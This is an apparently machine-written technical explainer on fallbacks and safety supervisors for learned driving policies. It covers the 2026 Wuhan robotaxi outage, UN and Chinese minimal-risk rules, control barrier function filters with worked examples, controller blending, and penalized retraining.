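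On March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that some people were stuck for nearly two hours.

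The police blamed a system malfunction without elaborating, so it is unclear whether detection or switching triggered the stops. Many cars stopped at about the same time, which suggests a shared cause, such as a server or a network. The fallback was inadequate because it left people in live lanes and the promised help came late or not at all.

In the next, smaller mass stop, around a dozen Waymo cars got stuck among crowds, traffic and closed roads after the fireworks in San Francisco on July 4, 2026. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that some stood there until their batteries ran out and had to be towed. Nothing in the article suggests a detection or switching error. Standing still was safe at first, but the cars had no plan for getting out.

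### What the rules ask of the fallback

*Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defines the term as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't be completed. An earlier version from the same year required a state that minimized the likelihood of a collision. The difference matters in a case like Wuhan, because a car stopped in the middle lane of a ring road is stable but not where a collision is least likely.

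The latest United Nations regulation for automated driving systems uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the regulation on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notification dated July 30 gives the countries that are party to the agreement six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. The draft fails only if more than a fifth of them object.

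The regulation requires manufacturers to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, have an audited safety management system, and monitor their cars after deployment (UN News, 2026). It doesn't prescribe an architecture such as Simplex. It specifies when a car must reach the mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes proposed guidance under which the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The examples range from driving to the nearest parking spot to stopping in the lane.

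The engineering association SAE wants the guidance to make clear that cars with and without a human fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules on the way, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). SAE also identified a gap in the reporting rules described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers must report a car's failure to reach the mitigated risk condition, but this requirement doesn't cover a car that reaches it in an unsafe place or causes conflicts on the way. The Wuhan cars and the Cruise car that pulled over would probably count as having reached the condition, although the injury in the Cruise case would fall under other reporting rules.

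The draft global version of the text tells the car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs otherwise, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group. This requirement closely fits the Cruise case, but the group objects that help may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. The first version doesn't address remote assistance, the bottleneck in the San Francisco blackout, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

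A minimal risk maneuver is different from an emergency fallback. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, normally limits braking in this maneuver to 4 m/s² and has separate requirements for emergencies. A supervisor limited to this gentle maneuver would have to take over as early on a dry road as the supervisor in the worked example does on a wet road.

China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, requires a car that relies on a human fallback user to perform a minimum risk maneuver if that person doesn't take over. The system must be able to change lanes as part of the maneuver, rather than only stop in its lane. GlobalAutoRegs gives July 2027 as the start date for new vehicle types and July 2028 for all types.

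The European Union's rules for automated valet parking, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), also cover the return to driving. A car that recognizes damage or misuse must go directly to the minimal risk condition, and may leave it if a driver switches to manual mode and drives the car. If the car only appears to have left its permitted area because of a brief positioning error, it may continue immediately.

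## Is it better to correct or retrain the learned policy than to switch?

A takeover discards the learned policy's whole command, even if slightly harder braking would have made it safe. Engineers can instead correct the command, mix it with the fallback's, or train the policy to output fewer unsafe commands.

### Correcting the command as little as possible

A safety filter executes the learned policy's command if it is safe, and otherwise the closest command that is. Most filters measure safety with a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in the states that a controller can keep safe and negative everywhere else. The command must satisfy

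dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where engineers choose the positive constant γ. Far inside the safe set, h may shrink quickly. Near the edge it may shrink only slowly, and at the edge, where h = 0, it may not shrink at all. The state therefore never leaves the safe set. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the filter solves a small optimization problem at every time step:

minimize ‖u − u_des‖² over all commands u for which dh/dt ≥ −γh.

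For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, h can be the room that would be left after the hardest possible braking, h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the obstacle. The distance shrinks at the rate v, and an acceleration u changes the braking distance at the rate vu/a, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ a · (γh/v − 1).

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 40 m from the obstacle, with a braking limit of 6 m/s² and γ = 0.5 per second. The braking distance is 18.75 m, so h = 21.25 m, and the acceleration must be at most 6 · (0.5 · 21.25/15 − 1) = −1.75 m/s². If the learned policy is already braking at 2 m/s², the filter changes nothing. If the policy commands a constant speed, the filter brakes at 1.75 m/s². If the policy keeps commanding a constant speed, the braking rises to about 3.6 m/s² within three seconds and then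 eases off as the car slowly approaches the obstacle. A switching supervisor would not act until the car was 27 m away, allowing for delays, and would then brake at 6 m/s².

The next table shows how γ affects a car that approaches at a steady 15 m/s until something slows it down. The figures don't include delays.

| Method | Highest acceleration allowed at 40 m | First intervention | Hardest braking |
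|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, γ = 0.5 | −1.75 m/s² | 48.75 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| Filter, γ = 1 | +2.5 m/s² | 33.75 m | 4.9 m/s² |
| Filter, γ = 2 | +11 m/s² | 26.25 m | 5.8 m/s² |
| Switching | no limit | 18.75 m | 6 m/s² |

The gentle filter never brakes harder than 3.6 m/s² in this example, so the car would also stop on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², even though the filter's model assumes 6 m/s². The switching supervisor with the same wrong model crashed in the earlier example. But gentle braking works only if the obstacle is visible from far enough away.

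The gentle filter also interferes with sensible driving. A policy could hold 15 m/s until the car is 40 m from the obstacle, then brake at 3 m/s² and stop 2.5 m short of it. With γ = 0.5, the filter would start slowing the car almost 9 m earlier. Hobbs and colleagues also found that, on the double integrator, their filters were slightly more cautious than their switching supervisors.

A filter needs more mathematics than a switch. A switching supervisor only has to check whether the next state is recoverable, which it can do by simulating the fallback as a black box. A filter has to calculate how h changes with each possible command, which requires a smooth h and a model with usable derivatives. The distance to the obstacle won't work as h, because its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration that the filter adjusts. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023),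 which applies these filters to car following, points out that such a function isn't a control barrier function.

Engineers must also show that the brakes and steering can satisfy the condition in every safe state. This is easy for the h above, because the limit on u never falls below −6 m/s² while h is positive. It can be very hard when there are several obstacles and the car steers as well as brakes.

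A filter with a precomputed h doesn't strictly need a fallback controller, but Hobbs and colleagues still recommend one for cases in which the optimization finds no solution. A fallback is also useful when the network's output is late or missing, because the filter then has no command to correct. A filter also assumes that the policy's plan is roughly right. If the policy heads for a blocked gap when the other side of the obstacle is free, the closest safe command may only slow the car down, without steering it to the free side.

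### Blending the two controllers

Blending, the weighted average described earlier, avoids a sudden jump in the command. In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) use a pacemaker to show how such a jump can do harm. If one controller paces the heart at 65 beats per minute and the other at 120, an instant switch can make the patient dizzy.

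Blending may also help when neither controller is reliable enough to be the fallback. *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots* (Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case, a one-tenth-scale car on an indoor track. One controller was a neural network that steered from camera images. The other was a conventional lane-detection program that used only three steering angles (straight ahead and 30 degrees to either side) and identified the type of track segment correctly in 89.6 percent of test images. In the curves, at the top speed of 0.65 m/s, the car left the track ten times under the program and eight times under the network.

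The first version of the blend used fixed weights. If the two steering angles differed by more than a threshold, the car slowed down and steered at 0.8 times the network's angle plus 0.2 times the program's, so 5 degrees from the network and 30 degrees from the program gave 10 degrees. Otherwise, the network drove alone. In the second version, the car learned the weights by trial and error, with rewards for speed and penalties for straying from the center of the track. It settled on a weight of about 0.95 for the network on straight sections and about 0.80 in curves.

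The team report 40 percent fewer safety violations (the car leaving the track) with the fixed weights than with the network alone, and 60 percent fewer with the learned weights. The counts are small because each controller drove only ten laps at each speed. The team compared the blends only with each controller driving alone, so the experiment doesn't show that blending is better than switching.

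With these weights, the blend can soften a bad command but can't overrule it. If the network steers 30 degrees left and the program steers 30 degrees right, the car still steers 18 degrees left. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for constraints that a system may break with some penalty. Staying on a track made of tarpaulins is such a constraint, but avoiding pedestrians isn't. The extra computation also raised the average decision time from about 80 to 130 milliseconds.

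### Penalizing unsafe proposals

Filters and blends don't change the policy, so it will make the same mistake again. Phan and colleagues used a simulated inverted pendulum to compare two ways of training a policy to stop repeating its mistakes.

In the first method, the fallback replaced every unrecoverable command during training, and the policy learned from the replacement. In the second, the training software recorded the policy's unrecoverable command with a large penalty but did not execute it. The fallback then brought the run to a safe end, and the policy learned nothing from the fallback's commands. Both methods therefore kept the pendulum safe during training. The team trained policies for a million time steps with each method, using two learning algorithms, and then tested each policy without a fallback from the same 1,000 starting positions.

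| Result of 1,000 test runs | Trained on the fallback's corrections | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable command | 1,000 | 0 |
| Average length (maximum 500 steps) | 15 steps | 500 steps |

The results in the table hold for both learning algorithms. Replacing the unsafe commands with random recoverable ones, instead of the fallback's, also produced policies that failed in every run.

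This is probably because the corrected training data contained no bad outcomes. When the policy proposed a dangerous command, the data recorded the fallback's command and the acceptable result that followed, so nothing lowered the policy's estimate of its own command. The penalty supplies this missing information without requiring a crash.

The same penalty can improve a policy after deployment. Phan and colleagues ran their simulated rover from 10,000 starting positions. The fallback took over in 456 runs, and the software updated the network at each of the roughly 71,000 time steps in which the fallback was in control. In 1,000 new runs without the fallback, the retrained network proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 and reached the target in 970, compared with 100 and 865 before retraining. Another three million steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably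 because the updates concentrated on situations in which the rover had got into trouble.

The retrained rover still needed its supervisor in 8 of 1,000 runs, although the obstacles were in the same places as in training. None of the pendulum's runs contained an unrecoverable command, but this only shows, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 0.3 percent of such runs would contain one.

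### How a policy comes to depend on its supervisor

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff of TU Munich measured this dependence in highway driving. They trained policies to reach a goal area in scenes of about 12 seconds recorded on German highways. A safety layer used worst-case predictions like Pek's to remove unsafe maneuvers from the policy's options. If no safe option was left, a verified cruise control took over. They trained two types of network with the layer and two without it, then tested all four with and without it.

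| Training | Crashes, tested without the layer | Crashes, tested with it | Goals reached, tested with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the layer | 0.8% and 1.3% | 0 | 87% |
| With the layer | 23% and 27% | 0 | 75% and 87.5% |

The policies that had trained with the layer couldn't handle dangerous situations without it. Krasowski and colleagues explain that these policies had never experienced such a situation and its penalty, so they hadn't learned to get out of one.

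Training without the layer and driving with it was therefore at least as good as using the layer throughout. Training with the layer also took 16 times as long. Its main advantage was that the policies needed only one million steps instead of three million, but each step took almost 50 times as long because the software had to check every option. This makes the layer a poor choice for training in a simulator, but there may be no alternative to a safety layer when training on a real car, where crashes are unacceptable.

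Dependence on a safety filter does no harm if the filter is always active and always right. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, with an idealized filter, a policy trained behind the filter eventually performs as well as one trained under the safety constraints. Adapting to the filter can even help. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the robot's policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. In *FAITH* (2026), performance fell when the policy was trained without exposure to the filter's effects.

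Some policies also need less correction over time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), a car learned to drift around a track while a filter corrected its planned path. The filter altered the path heavily at first and much less later, and the car learned faster than it did without the filter. But fewer corrections don't prove that the car could drift safely by itself.

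Real supervisors miss some dangers, and a policy that depends more on its supervisor crashes more often as a result. Suppose a supervisor misses one danger in 100, whichever policy is driving. A policy that would crash in 1 percent of scenes by itself then crashes in 0.01 percent, while one that would crash in 25 percent crashes in 0.25 percent, 25 times as often. Engineers can detect this dependence before deployment by switching the supervisor off in simulation and counting crashes, as the Munich team did.

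### Teaching a robot to stop by itself

Training can also build the fallback's behavior into the policy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, using simulated robot arms that had to unlearn a prohibited task, such as placing a bottle on a rack.

The usual test starts from the beginning of the task, which made existing retraining methods look better than they were. Liu and colleagues let the original policy start the task and replaced it with the retrained one partway through. Some retrained policies that never turned on a stove from the starting position turned it on in nearly every run when they took over a half-finished attempt. Others didn't finish the task but dropped a bottle.

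The new method relabels recordings of the prohibited task so that the correct response at every moment is to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. The policy learns these responses together with the original movements for all permitted tasks. When it took over a half-finished prohibited task, it completed the task in 1.3 percent of runs, compared with 99.7 percent for the original policy, and Liu and colleagues recorded no dropped objects or similar incidents. Another method, which taught the arm to return to its starting position, completed the task in 11.6 percent of runs and caused incidents in 4.1 percent. The new method reduced success on permitted tasks only slightly, from 99.2 to 96.9 percent in one set of tasks and from 94.2 to 93.1 percent in another.

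The team used only tasks for which they had first checked that holding still was safe, so the method assumes someone has already found a good fallback. A car on a motorway has no equivalent of holding still. The 1.3 percent figure is a good result for training but far too high for a final safeguard. The test may be the most useful part for Simplex designers, because a fallback also has to take over from whatever position the car is in.

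### The case for purely learned driving

Some developers of end-to-end driving want fewer hand-written rules. Tesla announced in the release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (2024) that a single network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in 2025 that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from data. One of his examples is a car that must either drive through a large puddle or briefly use an empty oncoming lane. A human driver weighs this up easily, but no programmer can list all such cases in advance. Hawke, Badrinarayanan and Kendall of the British company Wayve make a similar case for learning from driving data in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021).

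The Munich results support them on one point. The policies trained without the safety layer reached 95 and 97 percent of their goals when they drove without it, but only 87 percent with it. The layer prevented crashes in about 1 percent of scenes and kept the car from reaching its goal in 8 to 10 percent. Failing to reach a goal within 12 seconds may only mean changing lanes a little later, but a passenger would notice a car that often hesitates. The steering cap that lowered LMDrive's score also restrained a policy at the wrong moment.

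The usual reply is that good average performance doesn't limit rare errors. Nesti and colleagues note that neural networks perform outstandingly in many tasks but still misbehave when inputs are unusual, conditions change or someone attacks them. As explained earlier, road tests can't rule out such errors. A policy that causes one serious crash in 10,000 hours will probably complete a 1,000-hour test without one, as will a policy that is 100 times safer.

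This reply is sound, but it justifies only some rules. Elluswamy's argument is strong against rules that decide how to drive. It is much weaker against a supervisor that only checks whether the car can still stop in time, because that check depends on physics and traffic predictions and hardly at all on human values. In the puddle example, a supervisor with the rule "never enter the oncoming lane" would force the car through the water, while one that checked only for collisions would let it go around. A supervisor for a very good policy should therefore have few rules, all concerning physical danger.

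### Using the methods together

Several of these systems combine correction with switching. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* searches for a safe command close to the proposed one and uses a learned fallback policy if it finds none. The Munich layer first restricts the policy's choices and switches to its cruise control only when none are left.

On a car, a filter suits tasks with a good model and a continuous command, such as keeping a safe distance or staying in a lane. Switching suits failures that a small correction can't repair, such as a missing output, a corrupted plan or a choice of the wrong gap. Blending is useful mainly for comfort, when both commands and their average are safe. Penalized retraining can then make all of these interventions rarer.

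Retraining on takeovers can also make the policy as overcautious as the supervisor. More than half of the failed checks in Pek's drives around Munich were unnecessary, and a policy penalized for each of them would learn to avoid harmless driving. Engineers should therefore first separate the justified takeovers from the needless ones, and use the needless ones to correct the supervisor.
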